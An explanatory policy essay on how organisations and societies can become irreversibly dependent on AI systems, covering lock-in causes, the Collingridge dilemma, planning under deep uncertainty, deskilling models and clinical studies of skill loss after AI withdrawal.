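# Irreversible dependence on AI systems and policy planning for several possible futures

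## What it means to depend on an AI system, and when dependence is irreversible

An organisation or society depends irreversibly on artificial intelligence when it can no longer do some task acceptably without an AI system and cannot recover the ability at a price it would pay or in time to help. The subject draws on technology policy, where scholars have asked since the 1970s why inventions become hard to change once institutions have grown up around them, and on decision analysis, which offers methods for choosing when nobody can forecast the outcome. It has become a practical matter because banks, hospitals and public offices now let software make decisions that their staff used to make. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that in a survey of UK finance published by regulators in November 2024, about three quarters of firms were already using AI, and most of the uses involved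 some autonomous decision-making.

### Use and dependence

An embedded decision-making system is software whose outputs an organisation routinely acts on, for example by making payments, issuing refusals or opening investigations, without a person deciding each case. A model that scores loan applications and triggers rejection letters fits this definition. A chatbot that a loan officer consults when stuck does not, because the officer still decides.

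An organisation can use an AI system without depending on it. It depends on the system if it could no longer do the task acceptably without it. Whoever is responsible for the service has to define "acceptably" in advance, for example as a minimum number of decisions in a set period and a maximum number of errors. UK financial regulators already require something similar. Firms must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption the service may suffer.

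Suppose a benefits agency has 500 caseworkers who each decide 200 claims a month, or 100,000 in total. It then buys an AI system to decide the claims. On the first day, with all 500 caseworkers still employed, the agency uses AI but does not depend on it, because the staff could return to their old work the next morning. Once 400 have left, the agency depends on the system even if the software is the same, because without it the remaining 100 could decide only 20,000 claims a month at the old pace, leaving 80,000 undecided.

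### Dependence on a supplier, on the function, and across a society

Supplier dependence is dependence on one company's model or platform, and another supplier's product can reduce it. Functional dependence is dependence on having AI do the task at all, so a second supplier does not reduce it. The organisation instead needs people, or a simpler method such as fixed rules, that can do the work.

Shelby, writing for banks and insurers, sorts AI dependencies similarly. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could revert to a reduced or non-AI path, and "irreducible" if it has no viable fallback. The scheme suits a firm worried about an outage at one vendor. It can mislead when used to judge whether a task could be done without AI, because a firm may be able to switch models easily and still be unable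 to do the task without one. Suppose the benefits agency holds contracts with three interchangeable suppliers. If a court rules that a person must decide every claim, or if all three models share a fault, the agency is no better off than it would be with one supplier.

A whole society becomes dependent on AI for a task when so many organisations have handed it over that the means of doing it any other way are scarce everywhere. A single agency that wanted its 400 caseworkers back might hire them from its neighbours. If the neighbours have all automated too, there is nobody to hire, and the agency could not have prevented this by being prudent on its own. Shelby points out that a fault in a widely used model also reaches every firm that relies on it at the same moment, and no firm can tell from its own records how widely the exposure is shared. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial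 Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a literature review about environmental harm, adds that building AI into power grids, transport and water supply links systems that used to fail separately, so a local fault may cascade. The review describes how such cascades could happen but does not count any.

Reversing dependence on this scale takes public action. Governments can find out which suppliers the firms in a sector share, and UK law lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. A single employer also cannot sustain a profession, which needs new trainees each year.

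### Degrees of irreversibility

Few commitments are strictly impossible to undo, but some are harder to undo than others. Two measures show how hard. Withdrawal cost is everything lost or spent in removing a system, including worse service during the move to a replacement. Withdrawal time runs from the decision to remove the system until the organisation again does the task acceptably without it. For the benefits agency, withdrawal cost would include recruiting and training 400 people and the hardship of claimants who wait meanwhile. Lock-in occurs when withdrawal cost is so high that the organisation keeps its choice even if a better one exists. Contracts, data, lost skill and habit can all cause it.

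David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, used forerunners of both measures. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that he defined "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and that he also looked at how long the remedy takes. Unlike withdrawal time, his measure of time included the time needed to discover the mistake. With AI, that discovery can take a long time. Shelby describes a credit model whose decisions get steadily worse as the lender moves into a new market and its applicants gradually change. The model still scores every application on schedule, so the availability monitors show no problem.

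Some losses remain even after an institution has completely withdrawn an AI system with ample funding. The title of *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) refers to what remains in an institution after a system is removed. Training may restore lost skills. Records are harder to correct, because the system's old classifications stay in client files, where they look like facts and influence later decisions. Harm to the people affected may be irreparable. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud, with dual nationality among its risk factors. By Frimpong's account, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and in more than 1,600 instances youth-protection services took children from their homes. Ending the use of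 the algorithm did not undo this harm. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress.

There is less evidence about how a withdrawn system affects the organisation itself. Frimpong's other case is a hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and then dropped because it marked down women's applications. Frimpong acknowledges that no public record shows whether the tool affected how Amazon's recruiters judged candidates afterwards.

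"Irreversible" is therefore a word to use sparingly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) deals with far graver losses than a benefits office could cause, but its standard of proof also applies here. An organisation's failure to recover by some date shows only that it has not recovered yet. A claim that the loss is permanent must also explain what prevents every realistic way of recovering.

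Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer such an account for human skill, in the form of a mathematical model. Capability H and the share of work delegated to AI, D, each run from 0 to 1, and capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, at speed α, and the second represents forgetting, at speed β. Learning requires practice, hence the factor (1 − D), and existing skill to build on, hence (H + ε), where the constant ε is 0.01. When capability has fallen almost to zero, learning almost stops, and Park and colleagues estimate that recovery would take roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α. They conclude that removing the AI would not restore the skill on any timescale that institutions plan for.

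The equation predicts a faster recovery than the paper describes. If delegation stays at zero, learning compounds, and capability rises from nothing to half its maximum in about 4.6/α, about a twentieth of the time. Whether that means years or generations depends on α, which the paper estimates from school mathematics scores in 15 countries. The paper's forgetting rates are each fitted to a decline in skill observed in one of four earlier studies of pupils, doctors, drivers and pilots. Recovery after withdrawal, however, is the model's prediction about whole populations. That prediction is a reason to worry about letting skill fall very low, but it doesn't establish how long recovery would take.

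### The off switch that nobody can use

An organisation can keep all its formal powers over an AI system and still be unable to use them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in general terms, an organisation that retains legal authority and physical access but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative to the system.

Suppose the benefits agency can cancel its contract at a month's notice, and an engineer could disconnect the system in a minute. Auditors then find that the system wrongly refuses 2,000 claims a month. Switching it off would prevent those refusals but leave 80,000 claims undecided, so a conscientious official will probably keep it running for the claimants' sake. The official will face the same choice a month later, because running the faulty system does nothing to rebuild the staff.

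*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms which hollow out their workforce may maintain their output while losing the capacity to recover, and that they tend to find out only when something breaks. Written plans can also hide this loss. A fallback is a tested way of doing the task when the AI system is unavailable, but organisations skip the testing. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the manual process it relies on has closed down or deteriorated, even if the fallback is listed in the risk register. Human oversight counts as a fallback only if the humans are in post, can still do the work without the AI, and practise often enough to maintain that ability.

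One of Shelby's examples shows how an organisation can drift into irreversible dependence without choosing it. A firm gives first-line customer queries to an AI assistant but keeps a contact centre large enough to handle all of them, so it can still do without the assistant. Because the centre looks idle, the firm is continually tempted to trim it, and each cut brings the firm closer to being unable to do without the assistant. Sienicki and Sienicki do not regard this outcome as inevitable, because independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make an AI system easier to switch off.

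### The Collingridge dilemma

Those remedies are easiest to adopt at the start, when the case for them is weakest. Collingridge described this general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. However, in the words that Genus and Stirling quote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

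In the first month, while the benefits agency still has 500 caseworkers, it could drop the AI system with almost no difficulty, but it has almost no evidence of how the system treats unusual claims. Two years later, it may have ample evidence but only 100 caseworkers, which would make the system much harder to drop.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options that they could correct cheaply and quickly if they proved mistaken, and to keep several options open, rather than rely mainly on better prediction. He listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and reliance on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. An agency that rents an AI model sees few of these signs, which may be why such systems look easy to leave. The agency's workforce, however, is slow and expensive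 to replace. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say in it, but gave no method for identifying them or making sure that they have any influence.

The main objection to Collingridge's dilemma is historical. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety risks, argues that industrial democracies have often gained control of technologies late but effectively. Regulators cleaned up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the roads. Estimated yearly deaths in the United States from coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Civil aviation has become extremely safe. Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the strongest example of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people than its critics expected. The article attributes these successes to favourable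 conditions. Scientists already understood the pollutants from cars and coal, and aircraft and reactors were run by a few competent organisations that built in many layers of protection.

This history shows that late control of a technology is possible, but it offers less evidence that a society can stop using one. In most of these cases, people made the technology safer while continuing to use it, so they never tested whether they could manage without cars or electricity. The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant and aerosol chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was closer to a true withdrawal, but manufacturers had substitutes. A benefits agency may likewise be able to correct a flawed system long after it has lost the ability to remove it.

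*Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges that letting controls lag and then catch up works only if the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible. It also places artificial intelligence among the hard cases, which it calls weakly defined technologies, because the name covers so many different activities that rules for the whole category tend to cover too much or too little. This is a bigger problem for a legislature than for the agency, which has one system doing one task under its own authority.

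### Risk and deep uncertainty

Collingridge's early stage is marked by ignorance, which takes more than one form. The economist Frank Knight distinguished two in 1921. One is risk, which is uncertainty that people can calculate. The benefits agency can estimate from past years how many claims will arrive in January and how many caseworkers will resign, assign probabilities to both, and hold a reserve to match.

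Other questions cannot be answered from past records, such as what the supplier will charge in five years, whether the courts will tolerate automated refusals, or how the next model will handle claims that the present one gets right. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research organisation, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on how the main forces in a system relate to one another, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. The agency could face all three problems at once. Its economists may dispute what automation does to error rates, while claimants' groups and the finance ministry disagree about how much delay a more careful decision is worth.

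Planning under such conditions as if the future were known can lead to overconfidence and to policies that RAND calls "brittle to surprise". Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice built on predictions can undermine trust in the experts who give it. Some governments, including the UK's, have therefore begun to prepare for several AI futures at once.

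The damage from a wrong forecast depends on what the planner can still change. If the benefits agency can withdraw its AI system, the damage is limited to the harm done before the mistake is discovered, plus the cost of withdrawal. If it cannot, the harm continues for as long as people need benefits. The Channel Tunnel between England and France is an example of the second case. Most forecasts of its traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferry companies. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast, and its owners could not make it smaller. An airline that had made the same error could have sold some aircraft. When the benefits agency lets 400 caseworkers go based on one forecast about price, law and performance, its situation is closer to that of the tunnel's owners than to that of the airline.

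## Finding out what holds a system in place

To judge how hard it would be to stop using an AI system, an organisation has to find out what would prevent it from stopping. The causes of lock-in need different remedies, and removing one does little while another remains. Having enough caseworkers, for example, doesn't help if the law now requires decisions faster than people can make them. It therefore makes sense to examine each cause separately, asking whether the organisation could withdraw if it were the only one. The example used here is the benefits agency two years after automating, with 100 of its 500 caseworkers left.

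### Software built around one model's behaviour

Engineers adjust everything around a model to the way it behaves, so it is harder to replace than it looks on a diagram. At the benefits agency, they may have noticed that the model was nearly always right when it reported more than 90% confidence, and programmed the payment system to pay those claims without review. A rival model could be just as accurate overall and still be wrong about one in five of the claims it rates above 90%. The agency would then pay bad claims, and nothing would alert staff to the errors. A new model may also fail with the instructions that staff have refined over two years and the code written for answers in a certain layout.

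An agency can test whether its model is replaceable by running last month's claims through a rival model, with nothing else changed, and counting how many decisions differ and how often the software fails. A risk register that lists the model as replaceable is weak evidence by comparison. Past updates from the current supplier are also informative. If the engineers took four months to adapt to the last one, moving to another company's model will probably take longer.

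### Recertification

A replacement also needs approval. *Buy SI*, a guide from the US government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), tells federal agencies that cloud providers must have passed a security review called FedRAMP or be going through it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's name for AI.) The review can take far longer than planners expect. The news organisation ProPublica found that Microsoft spent five years seeking approval for one government cloud product. Reviewers had serious doubts about the product's security but eventually approved it, partly because they lacked the resources to continue the review. FedRAMP has since shrunk, although GSA maintains that its oversight is now stronger.

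An inspector should ask how long recent reviews took rather than rely on the official timetable, because one contested product waited five years, although that case doesn't establish the typical wait. The inspector should also list every approval the current system holds, including legal and accuracy reviews, and note which would lapse if the system were replaced. GSA advises agencies to reuse approvals that other agencies have granted, so a rival product in use elsewhere in government may be much quicker to bring in.

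### Free and cheap introductory offers

Customers get locked in by what they do while a product is cheap. The low opening price does not lock them in by itself, because a customer who has paid a dollar can leave having lost only that dollar. A case from before the current AI boom shows how customers' actions can lock them in.

In 2021, after Russian hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal government data, Microsoft offered federal agencies a year's free trial of one security tool, but fewer agencies accepted than the company had hoped. According to ProPublica, it then let agencies use the security features of its more expensive licence free for up to a year, and sent consultants, also free, to install them and train staff. Its salespeople advised agencies to save money by dropping rival products that were now redundant. An agency that wanted to leave when the year ended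 would have had to remove the new tools, retrain its staff and buy the dropped products again. The Defense Department had resisted the upgrade for years because of its cost, but began paying for it. The more expensive licence had a list price nearly 60% above that of the cheaper one.

Microsoft replied that it had only been meeting an urgent government request, and that agencies were free to use other vendors and had no obligation to buy. ProPublica based its account on interviews with eight former employees involved in the offer. The account is good evidence that the company's sales staff expected customers to be unable to leave, but weaker evidence of why customers stayed, since some may have found the product worth the money.

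AI companies have since made the government even cheaper offers. GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of the federal government could have Anthropic's Claude for $1. ChatGPT also cost $1, Google's Gemini 47 cents and xAI's Grok 42 cents. By May 2026, a GSA official said about 3.4 million people had access to such tools. In August, weeks before three of the deals were due to expire, FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported that the renewal terms were still largely unknown. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, said in a webinar that the deals might not technically tie agencies to one product, but that their staff's habits already did. She had warned in a paper that the government would lose its bargaining power at renewal.

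So far, the outcome on price looks milder than that. GSA (2026) announced a 50% discount on ChatGPT use for 27 months from October, and said the original deals had let agencies try the technology before a long purchase. By late November, its price list showed a 40% discount on Claude until January 2029, while Gemini and Grok still cost cents. But a discount on metered use does not cap the bill, and GSA warns that usage costs can grow quickly. The ChatGPT deal has no minimum spend, so agencies that keep using it do so because they are satisfied or because they have become dependent, and the published figures do not show which.

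An inspector should look for a written price for the period after the offer ends, work out the bill at today's volume without the discount, and then list what the organisation gave up while the product was cheap. Suppose the benefits agency pays $1 a claim, or $100,000 a month. If a rival charges about the same, the agency's supplier can raise its price only by roughly what it would cost the agency to switch. If all suppliers raise their prices together, the agency's only alternative is to employ 400 caseworkers again at, say, $5,000 a month each. Even ignoring the cost of recruiting them, the agency would save money by switching back only once the suppliers' bill passed $2 million a month.

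### Departed staff

A count of staff who have recently decided claims without the AI is more useful than an organisation chart, which overstates how many people can still do the job. These staff are also needed to train others. Suppose that each caseworker can train two recruits at a time, that training takes six months, and that recruits can then train others. If 100 caseworkers remained, the agency could have 300 in six months and its original 500 within a year. If only 20 remained, it would have 60 after six months and 180 after a year, and would need 18 months to get back to 500. If none remained, it would first have to find trainers elsewhere. In every case, trainers decide fewer claims while they teach, so the backlog grows before it shrinks.

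The inspector should also check whether the 400 posts still exist. An agency can often fill a vacancy within months, but recreating an abolished post may require a new budget.

### Lost skills and the "enrichment paradox"

Staff who stay can lose the skill too. The next section looks at measurements of that loss. Park and colleagues, whose equation for the growth and decay of human capability appeared earlier, also propose an explanation of how the loss could feed on itself. In a second equation, the share of work that people delegate, D, changes at the rate

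dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability and H is people's capability, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and D̄ is the population's average level of delegation. The constant γ sets how strongly people respond to the gap between K and H, and δ sets how strongly they copy one another. If the AI is better than people, they delegate more. They then practise less and get worse, which widens the gap and leads them to delegate still more.

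Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps to see where this process leads. Each person began with a capability of about 0.8. When the AI's capability was below 0.80, average human capability stayed above 0.80. With an AI at 0.85 it fell to 0.59, and with an AI at 0.90 it fell to 0.16. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises a population. They place the threshold for collapse at an AI capability of about 0.85, though it moved between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed the model's settings. Without random variation, the equations give no such threshold below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse at lower AI capability to chance fluctuations that tip simulated people into dependence.

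The threshold is little help in an inspection. Park and colleagues place real models on the scale by dividing their scores on professional tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. If nearly every current model is above the threshold, it can't be used to tell which deployments are dangerous. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis because their data support the rates of forgetting but not the existence of a threshold.

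The model is more useful for explaining why skill is slower to recover than to disappear. Forgetting is fastest at the start, when there is most to forget, while learning, by the earlier equation, is slowest when there is no skill to build on. If the two processes have equal speeds, full delegation halves an expert workforce's capability in the time full-time practice would take to raise an unskilled workforce from zero to about 1%. A small reserve of skill therefore makes recovery much faster. A workforce that starts at a fifth of full capability reaches half in less than a third of the time it would need from zero.

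Near-irreversibility therefore depends on the assumption that people learn very slowly from nothing. In the paper's sensitivity test, recovery time fell from about 78 time units to 28 when the constant for relearning from nothing was raised from 0.01 to 0.25. Slow learning may be a reasonable assumption for a society in which nobody can do the task any more, but it is less reasonable for a single agency, which may be able to hire teachers from outside.

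Park and colleagues also simulated regular work without AI. With an AI at 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised their final capability by 92% over the baseline simulation, from 0.159 to 0.305, which was still well under half of what they had begun with. They had to do two fifths of their work unaided to stay above 0.5. Frequent AI failures had a similar effect. Capability was 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. Because these figures come from simulations, the benefits agency cannot use them to determine how many AI-free days it needs. They do suggest that the agency should not assume one such day a week is enough to preserve skill, and that an inspector should test what staff can do on that day.

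Delegation may have a benefit that a single measure of skill doesn't capture, because people can spend the time they save learning something else. In a version of the model with two skills, total capability rose slightly when people moved all their freed time to the second skill, but the gain disappeared once the AI could do both.

### Missing records of the old procedure

Even skilled staff need to know the procedure. Suppose that a year after the agency automated, the legislature changed how savings affect a claim. The supplier updated the software, but nobody updated the caseworkers' manual, because nobody was using it. The manual still looks complete, but a caseworker who followed it would decide some claims unlawfully.

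A practical test is to give a caseworker the written manual and 50 recent claims, then compare the results with decisions that a specialist has checked. The inspector should also review past case files. Those from before automation may contain a caseworker's reasons, which a newcomer can learn from, while later ones may hold only a score and an outcome. The inspector should also ask who owns the current rules. If they exist only as settings in the supplier's product, the agency might lose its most accurate record of its procedure when it cancels the contract.

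### Laws and budgets that assume the system

Other institutions adjust to a system once they can count on it. The economist W. Brian Arthur thought this was the most common way for a technology to become locked in. People adopt it for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, users and the equipment around it have adapted to it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the QWERTY keyboard as one example. Its inventor arranged the letters to stop the keys of early typewriters from jamming. Employers bought it, typists learned it and teachers taught it, so it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

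In government, legal deadlines and spending plans often hold a system in place, as the typists and teachers did. If the benefits agency used to take 30 days over a claim and the AI takes one, a legislature may reasonably give claimants a right to a decision within five days. Returning to caseworkers would then put the agency in breach of the law, even if it rehired all 400. The finance ministry will also have spent the saved salaries on something else, and getting the money back would mean taking it from whoever has it now.

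An inspector can search the law and the agency's targets for standards that people could not meet at the pace they worked before the system was introduced. The inspector can also check whether the budget includes money for running the service without the system. Neither check requires technical knowledge, and both can reveal obstacles that the agency has no power to remove.

### Other adopters and Arthur's model

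An organisation may also keep a system because others have chosen it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) analyses markets in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. For example, many agencies might choose, one after another in random order, between an AI system and a human process. Half value the AI at 10 and the human process at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each time an agency picks an option, that option becomes worth 0.1 more to those that choose later, perhaps because suppliers improve popular products or trained staff become easier to find.

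Let A be the number of agencies that have chosen AI so far, and P the number that have chosen the human process. An agency that naturally prefers people compares 8 + 0.1A with 10 + 0.1P. The AI is worth more to it when

A − P > 20

Once AI leads by more than 20 adopters, even the agencies that would rather use people choose AI. The others were choosing it anyway, so every newcomer adds to AI's lead and the human process never gets another adopter. The same happens in reverse if the human process leads by more than 20.

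Until then the lead rises and falls at random. With these numbers, it takes about 400 choices on average for one side to win, and each side is equally likely to do so. The model doesn't guarantee that the better option wins, and a head start improves a side's odds. If a cheap offer gives AI a lead of ten, its chance of taking the whole market rises to about three quarters.

Reversing the outcome gets harder as the lead grows. At a lead of 100, even an agency that prefers people does better with AI by 8, so a subsidy of 5 for the human process doesn't change any agency's choice. A subsidy above 12 would lead every newcomer to choose the human process. Arthur reached the same conclusion in an earlier paper about governments that want to keep both options available, finding that small subsidies fail and large ones drive out the leader.

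This lock-in is permanent in Arthur's model because he assumed that adopters keep what they chose and that each new adopter always makes the option more attractive. If that effect runs out, as when a product has little left to improve, both options can survive. Arthur also assumed that nobody manipulates prices, which excludes the one-dollar offer. He illustrated the argument with historical cases such as petrol and steam cars, but did not estimate the model's values from data. An inspector can at least ask whether the system still gets better or cheaper for the agency as others adopt it, and whether the human process gets worse as others abandon it, for example because colleges stop training caseworkers.

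### Rivals who set the pace

Competition can keep organisations working in a way that is bad for all of them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models the choice between checking an AI's output and accepting it by default as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all of them make it. Suppose two contractors process claims for the government. If both check the AI's work, each earns 3. If only one stops checking, it works faster and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If neither checks, each earns 2. Whatever its rival does, a contractor earns more by not checking, so both stop checking and earn 2 instead of 3.

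Hila calls the result across a whole population "delegation lock-in", and adapts Arthur's model to describe it. The value of delegating to one user, when n others do the same, is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

where P is the quality of the results, C the effort they take, and r the benefit of doing what others do. Arthur's version has a fixed value in place of the first term. Hila lets quality fall once delegation is widespread, because errors spread and people lose the ability to catch them. By this formula, each new user still adds to the value of delegating as long as r is larger than the resulting loss of quality divided by C. Delegation can therefore become more attractive to each user while the results get worse for everyone.

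Hila does not fit any of this to data. The lock-in follows from the assumed order of the payoffs. The paper describes two other stable outcomes. In one, enough people who care about accuracy keep checking. In the other, institutions change the payoffs through audits, penalties and rules on disclosing where work came from. Hila thinks even delegation lock-in may not last if undetected errors accumulate.

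The inspector needs to find out what a real organisation would lose by slowing down. A contractor may lose its next contract, which the inspector can check by looking at how the government scores bids. A benefits agency has no competitor for its claimants, so the pressure on it is weaker and comes mostly from ministers who compare its costs with those of other agencies. The inspector also needs to know who pays for errors. If wrong refusals cost the contractor money, checking may be the more profitable choice, which would remove the dilemma.

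### Whether a whole society could lose the ability to withdraw

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect these pressures to act on whole societies through competition between states. No higher authority guarantees states' safety, so each must keep up with its rivals. AI that can do the work of skilled employees turns capital into labour, and a country with more of this AI could outcompete the rest. They conclude that states will need to adopt AI across their economies and bring it, carefully, into military command. They also count a gradual erosion of human control among the threats to national security. The two positions are hard to reconcile in practice, because the rivalry that makes adoption necessary also puts a state at a disadvantage if it stops to check whether it could still manage without AI.

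*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that people could lose power without a war or an AI rebellion. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers, and this reason weakens as AI takes over those roles. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how the paper applies this to three areas. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in decisions. In culture, AI-generated material changes what people believe and value, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, the state becomes effective but stops depending on democratic participation. The loss of power becomes effectively irreversible because the institutions people would use to reverse it are no longer accountable to them.

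The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with this picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that its effects on the economy and society will take decades, as those of electricity did, because people, organisations and laws change slowly. They expect much of people's future work to be supervising AI, and think firms will find poorly controlled AI too error-prone to be good business. This last point contradicts the payoffs in Hila's dilemma, where the firm that stops checking does better. Which is right probably varies by sector. An airline's mistakes have serious consequences for the airline, while a benefits agency that wrongly refuses a claim may face none unless the claimant appeals.

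Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, has a different objection, which is that in *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios each change reinforces the next and nothing pushes back. Real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. Jedlička expects opposition movements, differences between countries and personal resistance to AI to redirect the process, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. This criticism of the forecast offers little comfort about the outcome, since Jedlička also predicts serious social conflict and includes lock-in among the forces at work. Jedlička's historical parallels show that societies have shaped their technologies, but not that people will object while the staff and skills needed for an alternative still exist.

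To make their case, those who fear gradual disempowerment would have to show that institutions keep handing decisions to AI after the public has objected and while a workable alternative is available. They would also need evidence that losses in one area weaken resistance in another, for example that people who lose economic power then lose political influence over AI. Showing that AI use is rising would not be enough, because people can use AI without depending on it.

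The sceptics also have a burden of proof. The US government gave millions of its employees access to AI tools within about a year, so institutions can adopt the technology quickly. For slow change to be reassuring, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that organisations are also slow to give up their alternatives to AI, and that supervisors can still do the work they supervise. Jedlička would need cases in which an institution came to depend on an AI system, removed it because of public opposition, and then did the task acceptably without it.

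## Estimating how well people work once the AI is withdrawn

An organisation can test whether its staff could still do the work they now supervise. A drop in their output on the day they lose the AI doesn't show how much skill they have lost, because losing a useful tool can reduce output even when skills are intact.

### Four measurements

Suppose that one of the benefits agency's remaining caseworkers decided 10 claims a day before the AI system arrived and now decides 30 with its help. The agency switches the system off, and the caseworker manages 6. After three months of unaided work, the caseworker manages 9. The immediate fall was 24 claims a day, but 20 of those were the system's contribution and would have been lost even if the caseworker had forgotten nothing. Lost skill accounts for the other 4, and practice restored 3 of them.

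The agency needs all four figures. Without the starting figure of 10 claims a day, it could not tell whether 6 was a decline or this person's normal pace, and without the later figure of 9, it could not tell a lasting loss from a bad first week. The caseworker may still be improving at 9, so the agency would have to keep measuring until the figure levelled off to learn whether the loss of one claim a day was permanent. It would also want to follow some caseworkers who never used the system, in case claims had become harder for everybody.

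Researchers seldom collect all of this, and they most often leave out the measurement taken after people have had time to recover. Without it, a study can show that people did worse once the AI was withdrawn, but not that the loss was irreversible.

### Experienced doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that AI erodes clinicians' unaided performance. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared the examinations that 19 experienced doctors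 did without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. Researchers who started a trial after the AI was introduced would have compared this with the 22.4% found without it and concluded that the AI improved detection. Budzyń and colleagues point out that some of the benefit reported in earlier trials may have arisen this way, because the unaided doctors had already got worse.

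The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be pure chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But something other than AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The largest falls also came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which would be expected if those rates were high partly by luck. The doctors also kept using the AI on other days, so the study does not show what happens after a complete withdrawal.

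*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards, and none of these differences was significant.

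This result is only partly reassuring. With this number of examinations, a true fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline, would be within the margin of error. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The seven less experienced doctors did benefit from the AI. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with it and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no real change between the first phase and the last. However, those phases were well over a year apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

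Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI, which would fit both studies. They can't confirm this from their own results because they pooled all the examinations done after the AI was removed, and a slump in the first weeks followed by a recovery would not show up in the average. Researchers would have to test doctors repeatedly after removing the AI to settle the question.

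### People who never learned the task

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the wasting away of a skill that a person once had. It is fairly easy to detect, because people start to do badly in assessments they used to pass, and the remedy is in principle to restore the practice. An experienced doctor can lose a skill in this way, but a trainee who has had AI from the first day may never acquire it. An organisation that looks only for falling scores will miss the trainee, who has no earlier scores for comparison. Practice alone may not help the trainee either, if nobody has taught them what to practise.

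*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the pupils reviewed mathematics they had already covered in class over four 90-minute sessions. In each session, they worked through practice problems, then sat an exam without any help. One group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another with a version whose instructions were written with teachers' input to protect learning, and a third without AI.

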